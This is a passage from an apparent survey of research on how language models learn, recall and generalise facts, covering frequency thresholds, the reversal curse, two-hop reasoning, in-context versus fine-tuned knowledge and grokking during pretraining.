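Here α describes how quickly loss on web text falls as models grow. The quantisation model, which starts from different assumptions, gives the same formula when capacity is the limit. When Gu and colleagues varied the frequencies of the biographies, they measured an exponent of 1.15, fairly close to the 1.28 they had predicted. At that rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

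Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 showed a similar relationship when Wikipedia page views were used to estimate how common each fact was. The threshold would apply to each fact separately, and facts differ in frequency and difficulty, so a model is unlikely to learn a whole source such as Wikipedia in a single jump.

If a model has seen too few examples, a larger corpus will help even if the mix stays the same. If it lacks capacity, developers have to enlarge the model or make the facts more frequent relative to everything else. Gu and colleagues made facts more frequent by removing biographies from the training data. A model with 410 million weights learned almost nothing when the mixture included all 1.28 million biographies, but when they kept a random half, it got 37% of the details right across the full set. In a separate test with real Wikipedia biographies, they added short summaries of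 each person's name, birth date and occupation, and the model learned 20 times as many facts. Both results suggest that redesigning data can help more than adding to it, at least for small models and simple facts.

### Whether rarity is the cause

Rare concepts differ from common ones in more than frequency, and some of these differences could make them harder to learn. Many concepts in Let It Wag! are bird species or aircraft models, such as Cassin's finch and the DHC-8-300, that most people couldn't tell from their close relatives. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) compares "black" with "before". Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, but a picture taken before a game looks nothing like one taken before an exam. Words about time are much rarer in captions than "black", and they would probably be harder to learn from pictures even if they were equally common.

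A concept can also appear in the data more often than a particular name for it. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) replaces uncommon category names with more common synonyms, such as "cash machine" with "ATM", and reports that this can improve recognition. In those cases the model had learned the concept but was less familiar with the original name.

Counts of training examples are rough too. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 supposedly relevant documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. Verma and colleagues found that a person or style named in a caption appeared in the picture only about 60% of the time. Random errors like these usually make the link between frequency and performance look weaker than it is, so they are unlikely to explain why the link appears. But they do mean that figures such as "200 images" are approximate.

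Kandpal and colleagues used two tests to try to rule out the possibility that the rare questions were simply harder. People who answered the same questions with the relevant text in front of them did best on the rare ones, and GPT-Neo models tended to do the same when the right paragraph was in the prompt. The rare questions were therefore not harder to understand, although the facts behind them might still have been harder to memorise.

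The researchers then chose 100 questions from each frequency range and deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of the corpus. They trained a model with 4.8 billion weights from scratch on the rest. Compared with a model trained on the full corpus, it did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It did only slightly worse on questions that had few, because the full-corpus model rarely answered those correctly either. The full-corpus model had clearly learned answers from the deleted documents. But because the researchers deleted all of them, the experiment doesn't show how much a model improves when a fact appears in 100 documents instead of 10.

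Measuring how often a concept must appear before a model learns it would require training many copies of the model that differ only in how often the concept appears in their training data. Verma and colleagues call this the ideal experiment and estimate that it could cost about $10 million for a single concept. They compared different concepts instead, which assumes that one painter's style is about as easy to learn as another's.

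The experiments with invented biographies come closest to an ideal test while remaining practical to run. Gu and colleagues drew every person's details at random and wrote them up with the same templates, so no group was inherently harder to learn about than another. When they varied how often each group appeared, models learned the common groups and failed on the rare ones. Frequency was the only systematic difference between the groups, so this is strong evidence that rarity itself prevents small models from learning facts. The evidence on skills is more limited but similar. Gu and colleagues also trained models to calculate the slope of a line between two points, and the models almost never succeeded until the examples made up a large enough share of the data.

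## Facts that a model can recite but not use

Gu and colleagues counted a detail in a biography as learned when a model could complete a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is". A model that passes this test may still be unable to answer a question about her, name her from a description, or combine her birthplace with another fact. If that happens often, a model trained on a larger corpus could learn to recite a lot of text without learning the concepts in it. Researchers mostly study the problem with invented facts, because a model may already have read the answer to any question about a real person.

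### Biographies that models learn by heart

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. A program turned these details into six-sentence biographies, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on the biographies alone, then fine-tuned them (trained them further on a smaller dataset) to answer questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" The fine-tuning questions covered half of the people, and the test questions covered the other half, whose biographies were also in the original training data.

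When trained on one biography per person, the models could predict the first token of each biographical detail more than 99% of the time, but they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Much of that average came from birth dates, which always came straight after the name and which the models got right 33% of the time. Lack of capacity doesn't explain the failure, because one model had 682 million weights, almost 7,000 for every person, and still failed after training on each biography 1,350 times.

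Allen-Zhu and Li then changed how the biographies presented the same facts:

| Text about each person in pretraining | Correct answers to test questions |
|---|---|
| One biography, with the details in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One biography, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five differently worded biographies, with the details in the same order | 41% |
| One set of six sentences, in five different orders | 70% |
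| Five differently worded biographies, with their sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why this helped, they used probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to identify a person's employer at different points in the biography. In models trained on one biography per person, the probes were right only about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The models had apparently learned something like "born on 2 October 1996, studied communications at MIT, therefore works at Meta". That rule completes the biography perfectly, but it can't answer a question that gives only the name.

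In models trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies, the probe could identify all six details almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them. The details came in a different order each time, so the name was the only reliable clue, and the models tied each detail to the name.

Questions can have the same effect if they come early enough in training. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the models correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. But questions made up most of that mixture, and the models learned the answers from the questions first and only later connected them with the biographies. The researchers compare this to studying to pass a test.

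Real text is more varied than the single biographies, and models can benefit from variety in what they read about *other* people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies hadn't changed. With more natural biographies written by a language model, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Replacing the celebrities with general text did not have this effect, so the varied examples had to resemble the single biographies.

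*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) finds a similar effect in fine-tuning, where a little practice with one form of request helps a model retrieve other facts that it never saw in that form. These results favour the view that scale is enough, since the web describes many people, places and products in varied ways, and this may help a model retrieve facts about rare ones too. However, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that leading models still have recall failures.

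### Facts that work in one direction

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often can't. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented statements such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 wordings, and then asked about the facts in both directions.

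| Order in training | Questions in the same direction | Questions in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When the training text put the name before the description, prompting the model with the description made the right name no more probable than a random one. Larger models, more data and different training settings didn't help. Rewording had let models use the facts in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, but here every rewording kept the name and the description in the same order.

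Training on text that puts the name first teaches the model how probable the description is after that name. To infer the name from the description with Bayes' rule, the model would have to compare this probability across all the names it has learned. Predicting the training text never requires that comparison, so training doesn't reward learning to make it.

A fair test must also use statements whose reversals follow logically, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" implies that Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise, but "an eagle is a bird" doesn't imply that a bird is an eagle. A model that reversed every statement would therefore make mistakes.

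Berglund and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. This evidence is weaker because GPT-4's developers may have trained it not to discuss private individuals, although Llama models without such training showed a similar gap.

More text does not reliably solve the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that it persists in models trained on trillions of tokens, because many facts are rare and may never appear in the other order. They therefore trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. The sentence about Hawthorne, for example, would also appear as "Uriah Hawthorne is 'Abyssal Melodies' of composer The". These models did much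 better on reversals than models trained in the ordinary way with the same amount of compute.

Researchers can't easily tell whether the leading models of 2026 can reverse a fact, because the models' training data may state it in both orders. The more reliable recent tests use models whose training researchers control. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the fine-tuning data of a model with a billion weights raised its success on reversals from almost zero to 50%. So predicting text from left to right doesn't make the failure unavoidable, though many researchers had believed it did.

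But a model that answers in both directions may have learned two separate facts instead of one that it can use both ways. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied models trained to fill in hidden words, a method that reduces the reversal curse. These models could name a person from a description only if training had made them predict that person's name. Probes suggested that the models stored the two directions as separate entries. These results suggest that the usual remedies for the reversal curse work by teaching the model a second fact.

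### Chaining two facts

Someone who knows that Russ is married to Hay, and that Hay was born in a town called Showing, can work out where Russ's spouse was born. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts like these. For 450 couples, the training data also included questions such as "Where was Russ's spouse born?" with their answers, so that the models could learn to combine the facts. For another 243 couples, it included only the separate facts.

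All four models learned the separate facts, and they could usually combine them if they first wrote out the spouse's name. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Chain-of-thought reasoning, which most leading models now use, therefore avoids much of this problem. It helps less with reversals, where a model has no obvious first step to write down other than guessing names and checking them one by one.

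The failure isn't universal. Balesni and colleagues also taught Llama 3 invented facts that connected to real ones. For example, they taught it a fictional person's favourite programming language, then asked who had created that language. The model answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing any steps. It knew the real fact only about 65% of the time, so it solved very roughly a third of the questions it knew enough to solve. It also had some success when both facts were invented, if they appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

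One possible explanation is that the network stores the two facts in the wrong order. Text passes through its layers once, so it has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer and Hay's birthplace in a later one. If facts were scattered across layers at random, about half of the pairs would be in the right order. Balesni and colleagues forced all the pairs into the right order, and the model still failed.

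Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a better explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer model from scratch on an artificial world of entities and relations. The model learned all the individual facts and saw some of them combined into chained questions. It could answer a new chained question only if it had already seen the final fact used as the last step in other chained questions.

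In the example, the middle layers correctly identified Hay. But when the model learned "Hay was born in Showing" as an isolated fact, its lower layers found the answer and its upper layers only passed it on. The upper layers were therefore not trained to look up Hay's birthplace, as the question about Russ's spouse requires. This could also explain Llama 3's partial success, since the web probably mentions the creator of a programming language in many indirect ways, while Hay's birthplace appeared only as an isolated fact.

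To fix this, they passed the text through the same layers twice, so that the second lookup could use what the lower layers had learned. This worked on every type of chained question in their artificial world. Zhang and Chen (2026) set a harder test in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. The entity in the middle (Hay, in the example) had never appeared in any chained training question, and both a standard model and one that reused its layers got almost every question wrong.

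Zhang and Chen then designed a network that takes the middle entity it has computed and feeds it back in as input, as if it were a word in the text. Two of the network's three versions became almost perfect when the training loss covered only the final answer. When the loss covered every token, as in ordinary pretraining, accuracy rose and then fell, although the model could still recall both facts. This gives some support to Han and colleagues' criticism of the training objective, though the experiment used a small artificial corpus.

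Leading models answer some chained questions about real facts without writing out steps. Balesni and colleagues found a gap between answers with and without written steps, and it may shrink as models grow. But a model can get the right answer from a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" just because her name often appears near it. They therefore leave out questions whose subject and answer may have appeared together in training.

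### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Models can usually reverse or combine facts in their prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) measured how much it matters that the facts are in the prompt. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the same documents in its prompt, and measured the probability it gave to the correct answer and to several wrong ones.

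In Berglund and colleagues' test on invented celebrities, the fine-tuned model scored almost zero on reversals, while the model with the documents in its prompt scored almost 100%. The test offered four names, so random guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse than that because it always picked names it had been trained to produce, so its score reflects a strong bias towards those names as well as a failure to reverse the fact.

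The researchers built three more tests from nonsense words, so that nothing in pretraining could give away the answers:

| Test | Material | Example of what the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reversals | 100 comparisons, each in 10 short texts | From "femp are more dangerous than glon", that glon are less dangerous than femp | The prompt did better, but by less than with the celebrities |
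| Simple syllogisms | 69 pairs of statements | From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", that all troff are yomp | Fine-tuning beat chance, and the prompt did much better |
| A connected body of knowledge | 2,200 short articles about 110 categories | From "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony", that gruds are rony | The prompt did better overall, especially on reversals and syllogisms |

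In the last test, the prompt held only about an eighth of the articles, because the model did worse with very long prompts. Questions about a category remained difficult with either method if the articles stated only which larger category it belonged to.

Fine-tuning worked better on this connected material than on isolated facts, and the model could reverse some statements without help. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related statements gave the model another way to reach the answer. If the articles state that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, a model may learn to associate eagles with birds in both directions. Reversal tests on isolated facts may therefore understate how well models can reverse facts about a well-covered subject.

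Putting facts in the prompt probably works better than fine-tuning on them because the model can use all of them at once, in whatever way the question requires. Fine-tuning changes the weights only in ways that make the next token of the training text more likely, and the order of that text determines which associations become stronger. Pretraining also gives the model practice at using facts from its context in a new order, since documents often restate a fact in a different order a few lines later.

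This advantage depends on the model. A smaller version of Gemini did worse on syllogisms with the articles in its prompt than after fine-tuning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later part of the same series as Allen-Zhu and Li's study, tested models with 8 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens. The prompts gave three people's birth years and stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. When asked for the birth year of one of the others, the best models were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that improvement over guessing. So models also need a great deal of training to learn to combine facts in a prompt.

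### Training on a model's own inferences

If a model can draw an inference when the facts are in its prompt, but not when it has only learned them in training, developers can have it write the inference down and then train it on the result. Lampinen and colleagues did this in two ways. In the first, a model reworded and reversed each sentence separately, for example writing "zax are shorter than trillips" from "trillips are taller than zax". In the second, the model read the whole training set along with one target document and wrote out what followed from combining them.

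Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset raised accuracy on reversals of the celebrity facts from almost zero to nearly what the model achieved with the facts in its prompt. It also greatly improved accuracy on the nonsense reversals and syllogisms. On the connected body of knowledge, it often worked better than putting the original articles in the prompt, and it even helped with reworded questions about facts that the articles stated directly. Combining documents generally worked slightly better than rewriting single sentences.

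The method also worked better when the researchers split documents into single sentences. When a document states a fact in three ways, the model can easily predict the second and third statements from the first, so it learns little from them. Splitting the statements into separate examples removes that context, so each one trains the model to store the fact.

These results support designing data, but once the data includes "zax are shorter than trillips", a correct answer to that question no longer shows that the trained model has generalised. The inference took place earlier, while the original sentence was in the prompt, and training stored the result. This is still useful, because the trained model can answer without the documents. But it covers only the inferences that someone thought to generate, and most facts have far too many consequences to list. Yang, Band and colleagues, among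 others, have tried similar methods on a larger scale.

The evidence is weaker for procedures than for facts. Lampinen and colleagues invented a mathematical operation, loosely based on taking a derivative, that turns bˣ into xᵇ and has other unusual rules for sums and products. With only a few examples, the model usually did better when they were in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. Adding program-written explanations, such as "This looks like an exponential function multiplied by a trigonometric function", to eight training examples improved fine-tuning when the explanations came before the answer. They did not help when they came after it, which suggests that the benefit came largely from having the model write out a step before it answered. Explanations written by a language model did not help.

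The main experiments all used Gemini models and mostly nonsense words. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model did much worse with the documents in its prompt, so the advantage of the prompt may be larger for ordinary text.

### Inferring what no document states

Some models have learned facts from training that were not stated in any single document. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance and direction between known cities and places identified only by labels such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so each statement alone revealed little about a place's identity. The researchers then asked the model which city each label stood for, without including any of the statements in the prompt or letting it write out its reasoning.

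The model named the right city 56% of the time on average, and it could also use what it had inferred. When asked what people commonly eat in City 50337, which was Paris, it had to choose between French food and food from neighbouring countries. It gave the correct food an average probability of 57% across the five hidden cities.

In another experiment, the training data contained only inputs and outputs of 19 unnamed functions, such as one function turning 19 into 6. Afterwards, GPT-3.5 could often define the function, in this case as "divide by 3 and round down". It could also work backwards from an output to an input, although training had shown only the forward direction. It did well even on functions such as x + 883, which it is unlikely to have seen often in pretraining.

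GPT-3.5 did worse on all five of the researchers' tasks with up to 200 examples in its prompt than it did after fine-tuning. This doesn't contradict Lampinen and colleagues, because their questions required a model to find one or two statements and draw a conclusion, while these tasks required it to combine many observations. For example, it takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence. Treutlein and colleagues also chose tasks likely to show learning from scattered examples, and didn't let the model reason in writing about the examples in its prompt.

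The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 struggled with more complicated functions and was only slightly better than the baseline at applying one function after another. When the training data mixed two functions without labelling either, it identified them poorly, though better than chance. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks that both models attempted. This suggests that the ability grows with scale, but the models may differ in more than size.

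### What makes a stored fact usable

GPT-3.5 could invert an unnamed function, but GPT-3 could not name the fictional composer Uriah Hawthorne when asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies". Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this is because a function follows a simple rule, and the model had already learned to invert such rules in pretraining. Similarly, once the model had linked City 50337 to Paris, it could use everything it had already learned about Paris. Only one sentence, however, connected "Abyssal Melodies" to Hawthorne.

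A new fact therefore seems to become usable either when it connects to something the model can already use, or when the training text trains the model on the particular lookup that a later question will need. The single biographies did neither, since they trained models to predict an employer from a university and a subject, but the questions gave only a name.

This affects rare, arbitrary facts most. The name of a village's mayor may appear on only one page, after the name of the village, and no rule determines it. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with celebrities shows that varied text about other people can make such a fact easier to retrieve from the village's name. But such text may not help a model name the village when given the mayor. Berglund and colleagues included facts about some celebrities in both orders so that GPT-3 could learn that facts are reversible, but it still failed to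 reverse the facts it had seen in only one order.

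## When memorisation gives way to generalisation during training

A model that can only recite something might learn to use it with longer training. Small networks trained on arithmetic sometimes fit their training examples perfectly, fail on new ones for a long time, and then start getting nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. If language models grokked everything they read, a concept they could only recite would be one they hadn't finished learning. The evidence from large open models is mixed. In one study, generalisation came late, at a different time for each group of data, while in another it repeatedly appeared and disappeared.

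### Grokking on arithmetic tables

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables, which is the least demanding kind of generalisation. They used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the networks couldn't use its digits.

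In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of generalising to the other half until about step 100,000, and approached perfect accuracy there only near step 1,000,000.

The delay depended strongly on how much of the table the network saw. When it saw a large share, its accuracy on training and unseen entries rose almost together. On a task about combining permutations, when the network had 25% to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data made it take 40% to 50% longer to generalise. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, more than halved the data the network needed compared with most other changes to training. But the network failed to generalise on some tables. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised its examples, even with 95% of the table, so longer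 training doesn't guarantee that a network will find the rule.

### The rule inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network has learned by the end. Theirs added numbers modulo 113 after training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It converted each number into angles on a circle and added two numbers by rotating one angle by the other. It then gave every possible answer c a score that was roughly

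score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where k took five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, so the right answer scores 5. A single value of k would not be enough. If c is wrong by 8, the term for k = 14 is still 0.998, but the other four terms bring the total down to about 1.4.

Removing these five frequencies from the network reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. This is strong evidence that the network used the rule.

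Once Nanda and colleagues knew the rule, they could measure its strength throughout training. The network first memorised its examples. The rotation mechanism then grew gradually, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Accuracy jumped after about 10,000 passes through the data, only once weight decay had removed the memorised answers. A model that fails a test may therefore already have learned much of what it needs to pass.

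### Why a rule can replace a lookup table

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the switch as a matter of cost. Two mechanisms inside the network can both fit the training data: a lookup table of memorised answers and a general rule. With weight decay, training minimises

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

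where α sets the strength of the penalty. Once both mechanisms predict the training answers, the cheaper one is whichever reaches the same confidence with smaller weights, and training gradually shifts towards it. A lookup table needs larger weights for every example added to the data, but a rule costs the same for a thousand examples as for ten thousand. Above some critical dataset size, the rule is therefore cheaper. The delay occurs because the rule also takes longer to learn. In a simulation where the network learned both at the same speed, it generalised from the start.

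As the theory predicted, a network that had already grokked stopped generalising when the researchers continued training it on a subset of the same data smaller than the critical size. Its accuracy on the remaining examples fell from 100% to almost zero, although it had seen nothing new or contradictory. The researchers call this ungrokking. The theory also correctly predicted that the strength of the weight decay would not affect how much the network forgot. Near the critical size, at least six of 200 runs settled at partial accuracy, one at 83%, apparently because the two mechanisms were about equally efficient.

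This is discouraging for rare concepts, because if a rule covers only a handful of examples in a corpus, storing those examples may always be more efficient than learning the rule, however long training continues.

Something besides weight decay must also favour the rule, though, because Power and colleagues' best-known run used none. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training has a similar bias. They also expect a less dramatic change in language models, because predicting text draws on many mechanisms that vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. There may be no clear gap between an inefficient lookup table that is learned quickly and an efficient rule that is learned slowly. The delay is also neither specific to arithmetic nor essential to it. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, made networks grok on images, language and molecules, and eliminated grokking on arithmetic.

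### When a model runs out of room

Limited capacity could also force a model to generalise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, first measured how much a model can store by training small language models on random strings, which contain nothing to generalise. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token took 11 bits to describe and each string took 704. As the researchers added strings, the amount the models memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with a million weights could therefore store about 5,100 strings. Doubling the number of bits used to represent each weight raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

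Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with web text. To separate memorisation from general knowledge of language, they counted only the information a model stored about a passage beyond what a stronger reference model could predict. As the dataset grew, models memorised more until they were full. With still larger datasets, they memorised less, and their loss on new text began to fall, probably because a model without room to store each passage separately has to store what passages have in common. Morris and colleagues call this grokking, but they compared separate models trained on different amounts of text rather than watching a single model switch from memorising to generalising.

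By this measure, language models reach their capacity very early in pretraining. At 2 bits per token, the training text of Bordt and Pawelczyk's small model would fill almost 80 times the model's capacity. This supports the argument that compression forces a model to find shared structure, although Gu and colleagues found that models can fail to learn rare facts when capacity is short.

A model need not be full before it generalises, however. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that small networks learning modular division often generalised with no delay, even when they had ample room to memorise every example. To see why, they measured how long networks took to memorise random answers:

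passes through the data ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11 f)

Here f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. A network needs about 3,100 passes over the data to memorise it when f is 0.5, but about 37 when f is 0.1. Larger networks therefore memorise the same data much faster. Grokking began at roughly the network size where memorising became quicker than finding the rule. So a network memorises first only when that is faster, and it can generalise without memorising first.

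### Passages and grammar early in pretraining

In web pretraining, a model sees most passages only once or a few times, so it has little chance to fit a fixed set of examples and then keep training on them. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) tracked passages that the Pythia models had memorised by the end of training. By step 10,000 of 143,000, the version with a billion weights predicted more than 80% of the tokens in those passages correctly. Its score on BLiMP, a test of grammar, first levelled off at about the same time. Memorisation and basic generalisation therefore seem to have developed together.

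Eichin and colleagues also asked why some passages need repetition. They simulated a training step at a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and measured how learning from other text affected the prediction of each passage. For memorised passages that appeared more than five times in the corpus, the other text tended to undo what the model had stored, so it probably needed the repetitions to keep them. For those that appeared five times or fewer, the other text had almost no effect on average, and a few appearances were enough. The study covered only 32 passages of each kind, and the researchers had to estimate part of each training step. They could also stop a model reciting the passages by setting a very small set of weights to zero, with little effect on its predictions of other passages, so recitation seems to depend on only a few weights.

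Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, did find a delay between handling grammar in familiar phrases and handling it in unfamiliar ones. They used BLiMP, which consists of pairs such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. The researchers trained small models for 2,000 steps and counted a pair as familiar if its key phrase, in either version, appeared word for word in the training text. On five kinds of grammar, a model with 60 million weights reached 80% accuracy on the familiar pairs 100 to 900 steps earlier than on the unfamiliar ones.

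This looks like a mild form of grokking, in which the model learns particular phrases first and the rule soon afterwards. The delay here is a few hundred steps, whereas in Power and colleagues' best-known run, generalisation took about a thousand times as long as memorisation. The pattern is probably not typical of all grammar, since only six of BLiMP's 67 parts suited the method, and the researchers dropped one of those because it showed no delay. Familiar phrases also tend to contain common words, which may partly explain why the model learns them first.

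### Local grokking in OLMoE

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They used ten checkpoints spaced evenly through pretraining and took 10,000 training texts each from mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

They counted a training text as memorised from the first checkpoint after which its loss stayed low and within 0.05 of its final value. They set the threshold for "low" separately in each area, so that 20% to 25% of the texts qualified before the end of training. They counted a benchmark question as learned from the first checkpoint after which the model kept answering it correctly, with at most one later error. They gave each checkpoint a little instruction tuning before the test because the raw checkpoints followed instructions badly.

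Li and colleagues then grouped texts by the checkpoint at which they were memorised, and questions by the checkpoint at which they were learned. To pair the text groups with the question groups, they used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and chose the pairing with the greatest overall similarity.

Li and colleagues show four pairs of training texts and matching questions from mathematics. In all four, accuracy on the questions rose after the loss on the texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later. They take late memorisation as a sign of difficulty, so they conclude that the model also takes longer to generalise from harder material. Scores in mathematics and code began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised many more texts than it needed for common sense or chemistry. Li and colleagues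 call this local grokking because the model moved from memorising to generalising at different times for different groups of data.

The design exaggerates the effect, because grouping questions by when the model starts answering them reliably means each group's accuracy is bound to jump at that point. The delay between memorisation and generalisation also depends on how questions are paired with training texts, and similar embeddings don't show that a text taught the model to answer the question paired with it. A low loss is also poor evidence of memorisation, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on some texts may level off before the model has seen them. Muckatira and colleagues add that the instruction tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the gains.

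Li and colleagues also looked inside the model. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, so each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. They recorded each text's path, meaning the main experts used at each layer, as a string such as "3,1,5-9,1", and counted the edits needed to turn one string into another. Early in training, most texts took almost the same path. The paths diverged as the model learned individual texts, then became more alike again after the loss on a group had levelled off. Paths for mathematics and code did not converge in this way, which suggests that the model was learning structure shared within each area.

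The average distance between paths correlated with benchmark accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98 in the four areas, so accuracy was higher when texts shared more of their path. Training loss tracked accuracy much less consistently. But the correlations use only the checkpoints after accuracy began its steady rise, at most ten, all from a single model. With so few points, any two things that change steadily during training will correlate strongly. The paths may well reflect generalisation, but the study can't show that they would predict it in another model.

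### Mode-hopping in OLMo3

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed two families of open models through pretraining, OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion weights) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). They wrote six tests that need little compute and in which a shallow approach leads to the wrong answer.

| Test | Example of a prompt | Shallow answer | Answer counted as generalising |
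|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answers | Film reviews with their labels swapped, then a favourable review | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answers | Algebra problems whose answers are all 83, then one whose answer is 16 | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | Sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| What sounds true | Obviously true or false claims, then "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury" | False | True |
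| Intuitive answers | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Hidden identity | About 100 facts about an unnamed historical figure, then a question about the person's doctor | None fixed | The doctor's name |

On the successive answers test, OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call such reversals mode-hopping and found them in all six tests and both model families. In one version of the hidden identity test, the facts described Hitler. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, OLMo3-32B named him about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions about him swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

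The instability also affected fine-tuning. In experiments like those of Treutlein and colleagues, a model's ability to identify an unnamed function or city depended on which checkpoint the researchers fine-tuned.

Wen and colleagues tested several less interesting explanations:

- **General noise.** Scores on ten ordinary datasets, including sentiment classification and mathematical word problems, stayed stable throughout.
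- **The scoring method.** Marking answers right or wrong can make a small change in probability look like a collapse. But the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers swung too.
- **Unstable training.** One additional training step barely changed the results, even with very large adjustments to the weights. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.
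- **Too little training.** The models had trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as a standard rule recommends for their size.

The cause therefore seems to build up over many steps. Wen and colleagues suggest that general mechanisms compete for limited capacity with shallow ones learned early, and that the text in each stretch of training affects which prevail. This is plausible, but the text came in random order, so two stretches of 20 billion tokens should be very similar on average. Either small differences in the text have large effects, or something else is responsible.

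Larger models generalised more often. OLMo3-7B stayed near 0% accuracy on a letter-counting version of the repeated-answers task throughout pretraining, while OLMo3-32B often got it right. The larger model still gave shallow answers, mostly on harder tasks. This partly supports scaling, but a larger model also uses more computing power per token. When Wen and colleagues compared models trained with the same total computing power, the larger ones had no advantage.

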